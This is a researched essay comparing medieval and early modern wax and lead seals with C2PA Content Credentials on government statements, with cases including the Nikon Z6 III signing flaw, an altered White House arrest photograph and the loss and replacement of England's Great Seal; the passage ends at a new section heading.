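# Content credentials for official statements, compared with medieval and early modern seals

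## How seals and content credentials authenticate a statement

A seal is a piece of wax or lead, stamped with an engraved design and fixed to a document to show whose act the document records. Rulers, popes, towns and private landholders in medieval and early modern Europe used seals to authenticate their documents. A Content Credential is a digital record with a similar purpose, attached to a photograph, video, sound recording or document. It lists where the file came from and how it has changed, and it carries a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that technology and media companies formed in 2021, publishes the rules for making and reading these records.

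Some governments have begun to put Content Credentials on official statements (the texts, images, recordings and documents they issue in their own name) because AI tools have made convincing imitations easy to produce. A town that received an order from a distant king faced the same underlying problem, since it had not seen the king issue the order and had to judge it by what arrived. Chanceries, the offices that wrote, sealed and registered a ruler's documents, worked on this problem for centuries, and their records show many of the ways a sealing system can fail. Content Credentials on official statements have almost no history yet, and how much of the chanceries' experience applies to them depends on how closely they work like seals.

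### Matrix, wax and parchment

A seal was made with a matrix, a die of metal or wood with a design cut into it. The sealer pressed the matrix into warm wax, leaving a raised image called the impression. One matrix could make any number of impressions with the same image. Most designs combined a picture with a legend, an inscription round the rim that named the owner. The popes used lead for their most formal documents. Their sealers squeezed a lead disc between two dies to make a bulla, which hung from the document by a cord.

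The University of Nottingham's *Authentication of legal and administrative documents*, a guide to the university's archives, includes a green wax seal from 1230. The front is the seal of Repton Priory in Derbyshire and shows Christ in majesty. The back has a smaller counterseal with the name of Reginald, the prior. Fingerprints on the back suggest that someone moulded the wax by hand round its parchment tag.

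Seals of this sort hung from the foot of an open document, meant for others to read. The English monarch's Great Seal went on letters patent (literally "open letters") and other important state documents. When several people made a deed together, each of them sealed it, and a title deed of 1452 at Nottingham originally had six seals in a row. A private message needed a different arrangement. On a letter of attorney from 1428, the maker cut two tongues out of the parchment, one to carry the seal and a narrower one to tie the folded letter shut for delivery. Where the wax held a letter shut, nobody could open it in the ordinary way without breaking the wax. A recipient who found the wax whole could reasonably infer who had sent the letter and that nobody had read it on the way.

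Sealing documents is an ancient practice, but it began to spread quickly in north-western Europe in the eleventh century. The English royal administration adopted it under Edward the Confessor (reigned 1042–1066). By the early twelfth century great lords, bishops and some religious houses sealed regularly, and over the next 150 years the habit spread to people of modest standing. By the later thirteenth century a transfer of free land was legally expected to bear a seal.

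Hugh, son of Ailmund the miller, was typical of these later sealers. He had a little land near Hereford, and when he gave some of it to St Ethelbert's Hospital in the second quarter of the thirteenth century, he had a seal with his own name on it. Four other local men made similar gifts in the same period, also under seals in their own names. Yet the wax of all five seals bears the same person's palm print. The deeds are not all in the same handwriting and probably do not come from a single occasion, so an unknown man seems to have handled the wax for one grantor after another, even though each deed included the stock Latin phrase in which the grantor confirmed it with the impression of "my seal". An impression was good evidence that someone had used a particular matrix, but weaker evidence of who had used it.

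In England, no authority certified that the matrix an ordinary person used to seal a document was their own. Roman law, which the church and much of the Continent followed, required a notary to authenticate documents, but English custom let people authenticate their own with a seal. People did not usually sign deeds until the sixteenth century. By the later Middle Ages they could buy "personal" seals ready-made, so the coat of arms on the seal that Maude Brewes used in 1388 may have had nothing to do with her or her family, as the University of Nottingham points out. People therefore also had to rely on other evidence, such as witnesses. Nine people witnessed the deed that Matilda de Nevill sealed in about 1275–1300, and anyone who later doubted it could have asked them.

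### Inside a Content Credential

A Content Credential is a manifest, a packet of data usually stored inside the file it describes. The current version of the standard, 2.4, covers the common image, video and audio formats as well as PDFs and Office documents, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). Loose text is harder to credential because a sentence pasted into a message has no file around it to hold a manifest. C2PA (2025) divides the manifest into the assertions, the claim and the claim signature.

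The assertions are statements about the file. One might identify the camera, and another might record that an editor cropped the picture or that an AI model generated it. C2PA defines twenty standard assertions and lets organisations add their own, but every manifest must contain an actions assertion and a hard binding. The actions assertion lists what the signer claims to have done with the file, such as creating, editing or publishing it. The hard binding uses a hash to tie the manifest to one exact file.

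A hash is a short number that a computer calculates from the contents of a file. The same contents always give the same hash, and for practical purposes any change gives a different one. A toy version numbers the letters of the alphabet from 1 to 26, multiplies each letter's number by its place in the sentence (ignoring spaces), adds the results and keeps the last two digits as a checksum. If a harbour office issues the statement "The port is open", the T gives 20 × 1 = 20, the h gives 8 × 2 = 16, and so on to the final n, which gives 14 × 13 = 182. The total is 1,249, so the checksum is 49. If somebody changes the statement to "The port is shut", the total becomes 1,471 and the checksum becomes 71.

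The checksum alone protects nothing, because whoever changed the word can also cross out 49 and write 71. So the office signs the checksum. It has a public key, which here consists of the numbers 115 and 3, and a secret signing key, the number 15. To sign, the office raises 49 to the 15th power, divides by 115 and keeps the remainder, which is 104. That is the signature, and it goes out with the statement. A reader who wants to check it cubes 104, divides by 115 and keeps the remainder. With "mod" for "the remainder after dividing by", the two steps are:

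- signing: 49¹⁵ mod 115 = 104
- checking: 104³ mod 115 = 49

The reader then computes the checksum of the sentence that arrived. "The port is open" gives 49, which matches the signed checksum. If a forger has changed the sentence to "The port is shut", the checksum is 71 and the signature fails. To pass the check, the forger would need a signature for 71, and making one requires the secret number.

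This arithmetic is a small-scale version of RSA, one of the standard signature methods, and numbers this small provide no security. Anyone can factor 115 into 5 × 23 and work out the secret, and about one altered sentence in a hundred would have the right checksum by chance. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. A real hash function such as SHA-256, which C2PA gives as an example, has about 10⁷⁷ possible results. C2PA's explainer for lay readers compares the file and its manifest to two puzzle pieces that, in practice, no other piece will ever fit.

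In a real manifest, the signature covers the file only indirectly. The file's hash is stored in an assertion called the hard binding. The claim refers to every assertion and contains a hash of each. Under *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, the software then signs the claim on the signer's behalf. If someone alters the picture, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the hard binding. If they also change the hard binding to match, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they then change the claim, the signature fails. A validator, the tool that reads a Content Credential and reports whether it is valid, repeats all these calculations.

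A valid signature does not show who owns the keys. An impostor could make a new pair, sign "The port is shut" and pass off the public key as the harbour office's. A certificate is meant to prevent this. It is a document that ties a public key to a named holder, and a recognised body called a certificate authority signs it with its own key. Before issuing a certificate, the authority has to check who is applying. An earlier version of C2PA's explainer gave the example of websites, where the authority issues a certificate for a web address only after checking that the applicant controls the address.

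Under C2PA's rules, certificate authorities issue certificates to products, such as cameras and editing programs, that have passed a conformance programme. The core specification leaves the identity of people and organisations to optional extensions. A ministry's photograph could therefore carry a valid signature in the name of a software company, whereas Hugh's seal bore his own name.

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the authority that issued it, and anyone can set up as an authority. C2PA therefore maintains a Trust List of authorities whose certificates validators should accept, and a validator checks whether the signer's certificate traces back to one of them. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, reports that under an early specification people could sign with certificates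 they had issued to themselves, and tools accepted them as trusted sources. Validators now report such signers as untrusted. C2PA now calls a credential "valid" if it and the file are intact, and "trusted" only if the signer's certificate also traces back to the Trust List. An interim list was used before the official one. Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, from the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, says the interim list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026.

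A trusted timestamp lets people check a statement years later, after its signing certificate has expired. When the office signs, its software can send a hash to a timestamp authority, an outside body on a second C2PA trust list. The authority adds the time, signs the result and sends it back, without needing to see the statement. The Content Authenticity Initiative likens this to a notary's service. A validator can then confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was valid. C2PA warns that the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires unless a timestamp has been added by then.

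### Where the two systems correspond

| Sealed document | Content Credential | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Signing key | The matrix is an object, the key a secret number |
| Impression | Signature | The signature depends on the text, the impression does not |
| Cord or parchment tag | Hard binding | The tag holds wax to parchment, the hash fits only one exact file |
| Chancery | Certificate authority | The chancery also wrote and sealed the document |
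| Date in the text | Trusted timestamp | The sealer's side supplied the date, an outsider signs the timestamp |

The chancery and the certificate authority are the loosest match of the five. A chancery drafted the document, sealed it with the ruler's matrix and kept the register, so the office that made a statement could also confirm it. A certificate authority vouches for the holder of a key in advance and normally sees none of the statements the holder later signs, so it normally can't tell a citizen whether the harbour office really closed the port. The table has no row for the Trust List because ordinary sealing had no close equivalent to a public list of whose seals to believe.

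Seals and content credentials both show who issued a statement, not whether it is true. A landholder could put a genuine seal on a grant of somebody else's field. C2PA disclaims any judgement on whether the information in a manifest is true, and promises only that a validator can tell whether the manifest is well formed, intact and from a signer on a known list. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, that even after every check has passed, trust in the content still depends on how far the reader trusts the signer. A government can put a valid signature on a statement that is mistaken or deliberately false. This matters less for official statements than for news photographs, because someone who receives an evacuation order or a notice of a new tax wants to know above all whether the government issued it.

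### Signed PDFs and electronic seals

Institutions were digitally signing their publications long before C2PA existed. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) first released digitally signed PDFs of federal laws as a trial in May 2007, and added the federal budget in February 2008. GPO compares these signatures to wax seals on paper. According to GPO's *Digital Content Solutions*, other agencies can send in their files and get them back signed, with the agency's own seal on the page. However, if someone saves an editable copy using one method that GPO explains to users, the new file still displays the Seal of Authenticity but no longer has a digital signature.

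According to C2PA, Content Credentials use certificates the same way PDF signatures have since 2000. A PDF signature authenticates a finished document, while a Content Credential also records how the file was made and can be used for images, audio and video.

EU law still uses the word "seal". Under the 2014 eIDAS regulation, an electronic seal is in effect an organisation's digital signature, while an electronic signature in the legal sense belongs to an individual. If a seal meets the regulation's stricter "qualified" standard, the law presumes that the data are intact and came from the named organisation. National authorities publish lists of approved providers, and C2PA cites the European list as a precedent for its own.

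### Official users so far

On 6 October 2026 the British government announced a trial of content credentials in *Content Credentials*, a short notice from Government Communications, the Cabinet Office's communications arm. The tests would cover "some of our digital content" over the following weeks, but the notice did not specify which content. Anyone can put a file into a free tool such as Adobe's Inspect and see who created it, whether someone edited it or used AI to generate it, and whether it came from an official channel. The notice slightly overstates what the technology can do when it tells readers they can verify that content "has not been changed in a misleading way". A validator can detect that a file has changed since signing and list the edits the signer declared, but the viewer still has to decide whether a particular crop misleads.

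The US Defense Department's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction in force since 28 July 2025, recommends "durable" Content Credentials for the department's visual information, whether or not anyone used AI to make it. A durable credential has a back-up, such as a hidden watermark in the picture, that lets a reader recover the manifest if the file loses it. Under the instruction, staff "will" disclose that AI created or edited an image, but they "should" add credentials "to the extent possible", which gives press offices discretion. The department displays Content Credentials on its image service, the Defense Visual Information Distribution Service (DVIDS), and C2PA cites the site as an example of how to show them to the public.

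For background, the instruction refers staff to the January 2025 guidance from NSA and its three partner agencies. The guidance mainly explains the technology and argues for adopting it, but it also advises organisations on how to prepare. An organisation should first make sure that its systems preserve metadata, the descriptive data inside a file, from when the file arrives until it leaves, since any step that drops the metadata also drops the credential. It should keep its originals in secure storage, preferably read-only, so that staff can look up a disputed copy. It must also choose whether to attach credentials in the camera, during editing or just before publication, though its equipment may determine this. The four agencies consider active authentication especially important for recordings of high-level officials, and they suggest that credentials could help authenticate patents, court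 proceedings and official guidance. They concede that the technology is most mature for images and least tested for text. This is a serious gap for governments because so much of what they issue is text.

The agencies say that a missing credential should not automatically count against a file, since the publisher may have withheld the information for privacy or lacked the means to add it. A missing seal could be much more serious for a medieval deed, because cutting off the seal was one accepted way to cancel a deed while keeping it on file. The difference is partly that the law expected a seal on a grant of land by the later thirteenth century, so its absence called for an explanation, while Content Credentials are still optional and most files have none. The agencies foresee that credentials could become widespread and that the public may then suspect any file without one.

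## Deciding who may seal and what the seal vouches for

An institution that seals its statements must first decide whose act the seal records. The act may belong to one person, as Hugh's gift of land near Hereford did, or to an office that outlasts its holders. With Content Credentials, it may also belong to the machine that took the picture or edited the file. This decision determines who must answer for a disputed document and how much a reader can conclude from a seal that passes every test.

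### Clerks who sealed for others

Historians and a forensic expert found the palm print on Hugh's seal while studying 220 sealed documents at Hereford Cathedral, dating from the late twelfth to the mid-fourteenth century. They examined the backs of the seals, where the soft wax had rested in somebody's hand. They found hand or finger marks on 207 of the documents and could do some analysis on 176. Only 58 had prints they classed as good, and 52 of those came from palms. Most people's prints appeared only once, but the man who handled Hugh's seal also handled four others.

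The historians looked for other links between the five deeds and found only the recipient, St Ethelbert's Hospital. The land lay in two areas about ten miles apart, the matrices differed in design, and the grantors had no known common lord. The most likely explanation is that the hospital, which was gaining the land, also supplied the man who handled the wax. He was probably not its own employee, because the hospital had only a warden and three brothers in the 1230s, yet nineteen other deeds in its favour from the same quarter-century carry nineteen different palm prints. The hospital very probably borrowed clerks from the large writing office of Hereford Cathedral, next door.

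A palm print shows who held the wax, but someone else may have pressed the matrix into it. The royal chancery had an officer, the chafewax, who prepared the wax, and the man at Hereford probably did similar work on a smaller scale. The grantor would almost certainly have been present with his own matrix and may well have pressed it himself. The study is therefore good evidence that clerks helped other people to seal, but much weaker evidence that they sealed in a grantor's absence. In the first half of the thirteenth century, however, English bishops' chanceries began to take over formal sealing altogether, and a professional could express a bishop's legal authority without the bishop taking part.

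Once clerks handled the sealing, owners had to show their consent in some other way. In the late thirteenth century, Maude de Clovile's father wanted her to make land over to him and had a matrix prepared for her, but she resisted, pleading that she had no experience of sealing. Nobody forced her to prepare the wax or press the matrix, but she did lift the matrix out afterwards, which kept her involved in the sealing. On some fourteenth-century seals at Hereford, someone pushed knuckles or a thumb into the back of the wax. The historians read these marks, which did not authenticate the document, as a visible sign that the owner agreed.

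The arrangement at St Ethelbert's had an awkward side, because the party that gained the land helped produce the evidence for the gift. A government office that adopts Content Credentials also depends on another party, since it will normally sign with a camera or program that a company made.

### Products, people and offices in a Content Credential

Early versions of C2PA's standard allowed the signer to be a person or an organisation. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, ended this. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a review for the World Privacy Forum, quotes the drafters calling this a "philosophical change". The signer is now what C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* calls a "machine", typically the application, service or device that made or modified the file.

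One reason was privacy, since a photographer at risk of reprisals may want to show that a picture is real without putting a name to it. The drafters also wanted to keep the record of how a file was made separate from the identity of whoever made it. Neither reason matters much to a ministry, which wants its name on its statements. News organisations are in a similar position. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Kaye and Dixon that one international media company's identity was the most important signal of trust for its audience.

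A publisher who wants to be named now has to add an identity assertion. This is an optional part of the manifest, and a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), writes the rules for it. CAWG first met on 20 February 2024, a month after C2PA had taken names out of the core standard. The ministry signs first, with a credential of its own. The signing software places that signature in the manifest as one more assertion and then signs the whole claim on top. Slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation group that works on digital identity, divide the responsibility roughly like this:

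| | The product that signs | The person or body in the identity assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | Certificate for hardware or software that follows C2PA's rules | One of several kinds of digital credential |
| Can describe | Time and place of capture, edits, use of AI, source files | Who made the content, who appears in it, its context |
| Required | Yes | No |

Within the manifest, C2PA similarly separates "created" assertions, which come from the signing product, from "gathered" ones. Gathered assertions usually come from elsewhere, and the product does not present them as its own. A camera's signature can therefore vouch for the time recorded by its clock without vouching for the caption that a press officer typed in later.

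Suppose a health ministry publishes a video telling a town to boil its tap water, and the video has only the product signature. A checking tool would show the name of the editing program or its maker, the edits the program recorded, and perhaps whether an AI tool was used. The ministry's name would be missing or would appear only as unverified text. A hoaxer with the same program could make a video falsely saying the water was safe, and its signature would be equally valid.

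If the ministry had added an identity assertion, the tool could also show the ministry's name and who had vouched for it. The hoaxer could not copy that assertion without the ministry's key or a certificate obtained by fooling an authority. In its notice of October 2026, the British government told readers they could check whether content came from an official channel. A product signature alone does not show this, so the government needs identity assertions or some other verified link between the file and the channel.

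The name appears only if the checking tool can read it. According to Content Authenticity Initiative's *Reading CAWG identity assertions*, the group's software can read and validate these assertions, including those that a large organisation signs with its own certificate. C2PA cautions in its security document that the security of the name depends on which identity specification the publisher chose, because the core standard no longer defines how to express identity. The two kinds of signer are easily confused even in that document, which says that people and organisations are no longer signers but later describes the signature as identifying an "individual, organization, software system or hardware device".

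A ministry that adds an identity assertion still has to choose whether to name itself, the minister or the press officer who made the video. Under CAWG's *Identity Assertion* (2024), the signature means that the named party authorised the content or took an active part in making it. The certificate authority SSL.com uses similarly broad wording in *CAWG Certificates*, offering companies a way to prove that they created or authorised content. A minister's name on the boil-water video would therefore not prove that the minister had watched it. For routine warnings, the ministry's own name seems the best choice, because it stays correct when staff leave and people in the town want to know whether the ministry issued the warning.

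The Hereford seals have the same two layers, with Hugh's name on the front and a clerk's palm print on the back. Medieval readers relied on the name and had no use for the print. C2PA reverses this priority by requiring the product's signature in a manifest and making the name optional. That makes sense for a standard that also has to serve anonymous photographers, but a government that installs signing software and does nothing more will get manifests with the product's signature and without the government's name.

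### Genuine seals on the wrong documents

A seal bearing the right name gives no protection if the wrong document reaches the sealer. Pope Innocent III dealt with this problem in 1198, after forged papal letters had turned up in Rome and Milan. Most of the tricks he described involved copying a bulla or moving a real one to another document. Poole (1915), in *Lectures on the History of the Papal Chancery*, points out two other dangers that Innocent thought harder to detect. People might obtain a letter through an unauthorised route, or a forger might slip a false letter into a batch waiting for the bulla, and the sealers might seal it with the rest.

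In the second case the lead was real, the right dies had stamped it and nobody had cut the cord, so comparing the seal with a good specimen would only have reinforced the mistake. Innocent told investigators to look instead at the composition of the letter, the handwriting and the quality of the parchment. This was hard for a bishop several weeks' journey from Rome, and Poole thinks only the chancery's own experts could have judged the parchment.

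A poem by Henry of Würzburg, from the early 1260s, describes how the papal chancery handled petitions. Henry reckoned that it had about a hundred scribes. In his account, a petitioner's request was written out on the first day and went before the pope on the second. A scribe made the fair copy of the reply on the third day, the sealers added the bulla on the fourth, and the petitioner could leave Rome on the fifth. The scribes sent their fair copies back for checking, and an officer called the corrector could order a new one. The poem was written by an admirer sixty years after Innocent's warning, so it is only a rough guide to conditions in 1198. Still, an office that handled so many letters for impatient visitors must have offered chances to slip in an unapproved one.

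Innocent had already ordered that papal letters be collected only from the pope or the official who handed them out, though people of high rank could send a messenger. The rule was a reasonable response to letters that left by unauthorised routes, but it was less effective against a false letter in a batch of genuine ones, which could leave the chancery the same way they did.

A comparable mistake occurred with a camera in 2025. On 27 August Nikon released software that let its Z6 III sign photographs with Content Credentials, a service aimed mainly at media organisations and others who needed a high level of trustworthiness. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would also sign an image it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reports that his test picture, which read "Hacked by Horshack!", passed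 the Content Authenticity Initiative's online check. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he later got an obviously AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane verified as a real photograph.

Horshack got the camera to make a genuine signature with its own key, without breaking the cryptography or stealing the key. One of the camera's ordinary functions had let in a picture from outside, and the software did not check its origin before signing. C2PA's list of threats includes attempts to make a real camera sign false images, so the general danger was known. Nikon described the service as a beta, or trial version, although it was open to the public. The company suspended the service and, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*, told customers that it would invalidate the certificates already on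 their cameras.

The papal sealers and the camera failed at the same point, between approving a document and sealing it, so a perfect seal would not have helped either of them. A letter slipped into the pile was one sheet of parchment, and an alert official might have read it and stopped it. No official checked what the camera signed, and the gap in its rules could affect every Z6 III with the same software. But a camera's maker can close such a gap in a way that Innocent could not. PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could stop the camera from signing pictures made with the function concerned. The camera would then sign fewer pictures, but its signatures would be more reliable.

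A press office that signs automatically could easily recreate the papal problem. If its software signs every file that reaches the last stage of publication, the signature shows only that a file got that far. For the signature to show more, somebody with authority has to approve the final version, and the software has to sign only that version. The office would also need a record of what it approved, so that it could find any file signed without approval.

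### When the official statement misleads

In the papal and Nikon cases, somebody got a genuine seal onto material that the seal's owner had not meant to endorse. An institution can also mislead people with material it intends to publish, and better control of the seal does not prevent this.

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in St Paul, Minnesota. At 10:21 that morning, Washington time, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted on X a photograph of the arrest showing Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. At 10:54 the White House posted a version in which she is crying. The Journal's *White House shares altered image showing arrest of civil rights attorney* (2026), an Associated Press fact check, gives these times and points to details that match in both, such as the position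 of a badge and the light through a curtain. The pictures therefore could not show two different moments of the arrest. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, Jordan Kushner, who was there, said she was calm throughout.

The White House did not claim that the picture was accurate. When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, replied on X that "the memes will continue". Official channels had posted many AI-made images before, but Fortune (2026) notes that those included cartoonlike visuals, whereas this one looked real. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* reports that it had no watermark or other visible sign of alteration.

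If the White House had signed the picture with an identity assertion in its own name, anyone who checked could have confirmed that the White House issued it and that nobody had changed it since. But the picture would still have falsely shown the woman crying during her arrest.

The White House would largely have decided whether the credential revealed anything more. If its staff had made the change in a program that records edits, and had kept the record, the manifest could have listed an AI edit and named the original photograph as a source. A reader who opened the manifest would then have had good reason to compare the two versions. But staff could have signed the finished picture just before publication, using software that had no record of the earlier edit, and a reader would then have learned only who published it. Some readers might have trusted the picture more if they took a valid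 credential as a sign that the scene was real.

People found the alteration because Noem had posted the original half an hour earlier. Automatic detection was less reliable. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes tests with SynthID, Google's system for finding the hidden marks that its AI tools leave in images. The first test indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but a later one indicated that the picture was authentic, and Google could not explain the discrepancy. A signed history of edits would have been easier to interpret, if the White House had chosen to supply one.

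A credential would have been more useful for establishing who was responsible for the image. The Intercept had to use image-search tools to work out that the White House account was apparently the first to post the altered version. The White House never denied posting it, so proof of origin mattered little in this case, but another government might claim that an embarrassing picture was a forgery, and a valid signature in its own name would make that claim hard to maintain. The person in the picture might need such proof too. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer with no stated role in the case, told The Intercept that he would try to use the image as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, another lawyer, doubted that a judge would impose any meaningful penalty over it.

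### What a sealer can deny in law

Medieval English law made it difficult for people to disown a document under their own seal. Under the rule for debts in *Glanvill*, a law book of the late 1180s, a man who admitted in court that the seal on a charter was his had to honour the charter, even if he said he had never made it. To escape, he would have had to deny the seal itself, which could be risky for an ordinary landholder because the other side might produce witnesses or another document with the same impression.

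By the end of the thirteenth century, a seal's owner could also deny having consented to its use. In 1293 the monks of St Swithin's Priory in Winchester argued before the Common Bench, one of the royal courts, that a bond under their seal was invalid. They accepted that the seal was theirs but said that someone had attached it without their agreement. In such disputes, the owner's hand on the matrix or thumb in the wax could serve as evidence of consent, even if a clerk had prepared the wax and pressed the matrix.

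EU law also presumes that a document with a qualified electronic seal is unaltered and comes from the seal's owner, so anyone who disputes either point has to bring evidence. A ministry that wanted to disown its own sealed order might have to show, for example, that an intruder had used its seal. Citizens can rely on the order without first proving that the ministry issued it.

The presumption covers less than a medieval seal did. Hugh's seal showed where the deed came from and that he had decided to give the land away. The EU regulation separates the two. It gives an individual's qualified electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one, while an organisation's seal is evidence of origin and integrity. If an arrest photograph were altered and then given a qualified seal, a court would presume that the picture came from the named office and had not changed since sealing. The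 court could still find that the picture was false.

A Content Credential does not carry this presumption. According to LF Decentralized Trust, the product certificates behind C2PA signatures have been restricted to C2PA use since July 2025, so a ministry would need a separate certificate from a provider on a national list to make a qualified seal. An identity assertion in the ministry's name would probably still count as an ordinary electronic seal, which courts cannot reject just because it is electronic or not qualified. But if someone disputed the boil-water video, the ministry would have to prove that the video was its own.

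## Guarding the matrix or the signing key

A government that disowns a statement under its own seal has to explain how somebody else used the seal. The explanation depends on who could get at the matrix or the signing key and whether anyone would have noticed.

### Keepers and broken dies

The Lord Chancellor kept England's Great Seal by ancient custom. Sometimes a Lord Keeper held it instead, and an act of 1562 gave him equal standing with the chancellor (Cooper and Jago, 2021, in *Picturing Parliament*). Elizabeth I personally handed the silver matrix to senior courtiers. It was kept in a richly decorated purse, which was customarily replaced every year. The Royal Mint repeats a story that Lord Eldon, chancellor in the early nineteenth century, received so many purses that his wife made them into bed hangings.

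In February 1677 Thomas Sadler broke into the house of the chancellor, Lord Finch, and stole his ceremonial mace and two purses set with pearls. Lincoln's Inn, a London society of barristers, gives the values from the Old Bailey case as £100 for the mace and £40 for the purses. Sadler did not get the seal, apparently because Finch slept with it under his pillow.

This arrangement relied on one man, who could be robbed or change sides. Towns and religious houses often kept a common seal in a chest with several locks and gave the keys to different members, so that nobody could use it alone. Parliament did something similar when it made its own Great Seal in 1643. Under its *Ordinance for making a New Great Seal, and for annulling the King's*, six commissioners kept the seal, two from the Lords and four from the Commons. At least three had to act together, including at least one from each House.

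A matrix could also be misused after its owner died. Anyone who had a dead king's matrix could backdate a grant to his lifetime and seal it with a genuine impression. Breaking the matrix prevented this. James I broke Elizabeth's last Great Seal with a hammer at Hampton Court in July 1603, about four months after her death. But new monarchs did not always do this, and Henry VIII used his father's seal at the start of his reign.

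The popes followed the custom in part. According to the University of Rochester's *Papal Bull addressed to the Chapter of Saint Peter in Mainz*, each pope had a personal seal for his whole pontificate, with his name on the front and the heads of St Peter and St Paul on the back. A new pope therefore needed a new die for the front, but the apostles' die could be reused. Poole notes that one was used for nearly seventy years, until 1252, partly because the hammer did less damage to that side. A thief who stole the apostles' die would still have needed a die with the right pope's name.

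Guarding the dies did not protect a lead seal that had already left Rome. Gregory VII, pope from 1073 to 1085, twice sent letters without the usual lead bulla in times of difficulty. According to his explanation, which the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Papal Diplomatics* gives in Latin, he had hesitated to attach the lead in case his enemies captured it and used it for some falsification. He feared that someone would move the finished seal from his letter to a forged one. Poole thinks he probably used wax instead. The precaution meant that a genuine papal letter arrived without the mark its readers expected. A press office does not have to leave the signature off a file that enemies might intercept, because the signature is useless on any other file.

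### The Great Seal in 1643, 1688 and 1784

In May 1642, as king and Parliament moved towards civil war, the Lord Keeper, Edward Littleton, gave the Great Seal to a messenger from Charles I and then joined the king at York. Parliament dated the loss to 22 May and accused Littleton of carrying the seal away "secretly and perfidiously". To the king's side, nothing had been lost, because his own officer had returned his seal. Charles kept the seal in his bedchamber.

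Parliament now had no way to issue documents that needed the seal. On 11 May 1643 the Commons resolved to replace it, and in July they offered Thomas Simon, a former royal engraver, £100 up front to make another. Some members were alarmed. Cooper and Jago explain that a new design would have amounted to imagining the king's death, which was treason by ancient definition, while a duplicate risked treason by forgery. The Commons chose the duplicate, and the Lords eventually agreed.

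In the ordinance of 10 November, Parliament annulled a long list of acts passed under the king's seal since 22 May 1642, and anything passed under it in future. Anyone who relied on such a document was to count as a public enemy. Charles I replied from Oxford two weeks later. *A Proclamation touching the Counterfeit Great seal* (1643) declared that whatever Parliament sealed was void and threatened anyone who obeyed it with the most severe penalties.

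England therefore had two Great Seals that looked much the same. A sheriff who received a commission could not tell from the wax whether it was valid, since the dispute was over who had the right to seal. Charles did try to prevent the same confusion over the less important seal of the Court of Wards, a royal court that dealt with the estates of under-age heirs. Parliament had kept the old seal, so he ordered a new one with the regalia of the Prince of Wales to tell them apart.

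Military victory decided the larger dispute. After Oxford surrendered in 1646, Parliament destroyed the king's captured seals in front of both Houses. On 8 February 1649, nine days after Charles's execution, the Commons broke their own royal seal and gave the pieces to its former keepers. If rival governments claimed the same ministry today, each might hold a working signing key. A certificate authority, quite possibly a foreign company, would then have to decide whose certificate to keep. No outsider had that power over the seals of 1643.

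James II disposed of his Great Seal during his first flight from London, in the early hours of 11 December 1688. The usual story is that he dropped it in the Thames, but historians have disagreed. Jenkinson (1943), in *What happened to the Great Seal of James II?*, collected the rival versions: the king destroyed it, threw it in the river himself, told someone else to do so or gave it to the queen, or his chancellor, Jeffreys, carried it off. Jenkinson argued that William and Mary had altered James's matrix to make their own seal of 1689, because the reverse of their seal was almost identical to James's, with a figure of Mary on horseback crudely added.

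*The Great Seal of James II* (1962), a reply to Jenkinson, defends the story that the seal went into the Thames. Its main witness is Gilbert Burnet, a bishop close to William, who published the story soon afterwards. Burnet had many political enemies, and the Commons later ordered the pamphlet burned for its politics, yet nobody seems to have challenged what he wrote about the seal. He added that a fisherman found it near Vauxhall some months later, but the Privy Council's register for April and May 1689 does not mention a recovery. Impressions could look alike because the design was copied as easily as because the metal was reused, so the river story seems more likely. James or his officials stated only that he had destroyed the seal.

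That statement comes from a 1693 order in which the exiled James commissioned a second new seal, so he evidently still meant to seal documents as king. In England, three new commissioners for the Great Seal took their oaths on 5 March 1689, twelve weeks after his flight. One contemporary reported that they had sealed "many writs" by 13 March.

The third loss was an ordinary burglary, though few people at the time believed it. On the night of 23 March 1784, burglars broke into the house of the Lord Chancellor, Edward Thurlow, in Great Ormond Street, London. According to a government notice in The Gazette, they took the Great Seal, two silver-hilted swords and some money. Parliament was about to be dissolved, which required the seal, and satirists accused the opposition of stealing it to delay the election.

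If that was the plan, it gained almost no time. The Privy Council's minutes, printed with The Gazette's *A Proclamation, For Dissolving this present Parliament*, record that the king's chief engraver had a new seal ready on 25 March. George III approved it, handed it to Thurlow and dissolved Parliament the same day. *Who “stole the great seal of England”?* (2022), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, adds that the engraver put "1784" on the replacement in several places, so its impressions differed from any the thieves might make with the stolen one.

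The Royal Mint writes that nobody caught the culprits, but Boston 1775 cites two sources that complicate this account. A newspaper reported in April 1784 that William Vandeput was in jail for the burglary and that a receiver had melted the seal into an ingot. A 1785 broadside about Vandeput's execution for stealing silk claims that a court had already tried him for taking the seal and acquitted him for lack of evidence. Neither source is a court record, but a thief who sold the seal for its metal was probably not interested in forging commissions.

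Parliament went almost eighteen months without a Great Seal, William's supporters twelve weeks, and Thurlow less than two days. In 1784 everyone agreed who could order a replacement, whereas in 1642 the two sides were fighting over that authority. Engraving time explains little of the difference, since Simon's Commonwealth seal of 1649 took less than two weeks from order to delivery.

### Counterfeit matrices and the treason law

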